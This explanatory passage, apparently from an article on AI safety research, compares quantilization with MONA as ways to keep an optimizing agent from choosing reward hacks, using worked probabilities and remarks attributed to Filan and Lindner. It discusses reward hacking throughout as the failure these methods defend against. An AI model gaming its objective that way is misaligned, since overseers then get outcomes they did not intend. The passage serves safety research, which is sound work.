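Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, has the agent choose at random from, say, the top 10 per cent of plans instead of taking the best one. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is a hack, and every hack scores higher than every other plan. An agent that chooses from the top 10 per cent then picks a hack 1 per cent of the time. This rises to 10 per cent if it chooses from the top 1 per cent, and to 100 per cent if it chooses from the top 0.1 per cent. Developers therefore need to know roughly how rare hacks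 are. Farquhar and colleagues add that it is hard to decide which collection of plans the agent should choose from.

Quantilization also gives up some brilliant strategies. If a human player had a one in ten thousand chance of choosing Move 37, an agent that picks from the top 1 per cent of humanlike moves would play it at most 1 per cent of the time. A MONA agent would learn to play it reliably if the overseer rated it highest, and wouldn't learn it otherwise.

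Filan guessed that quantilization would perform better than MONA but be harder to set up. Lindner didn't think either was clearly better, because developers can adjust both to favour safety or performance, and he wanted experiments comparing them. He was also interested in combining cautious optimization with foresight from a separate source such as approval. For example, an agent could choose at random from the 10 per cent of steps with the highest approval. If the overseer wrongly gave one step in 1,000 the top score, this agent would take that step about 1 per cent of the time, whereas a MONA agent that fully maximized approval would always take it.
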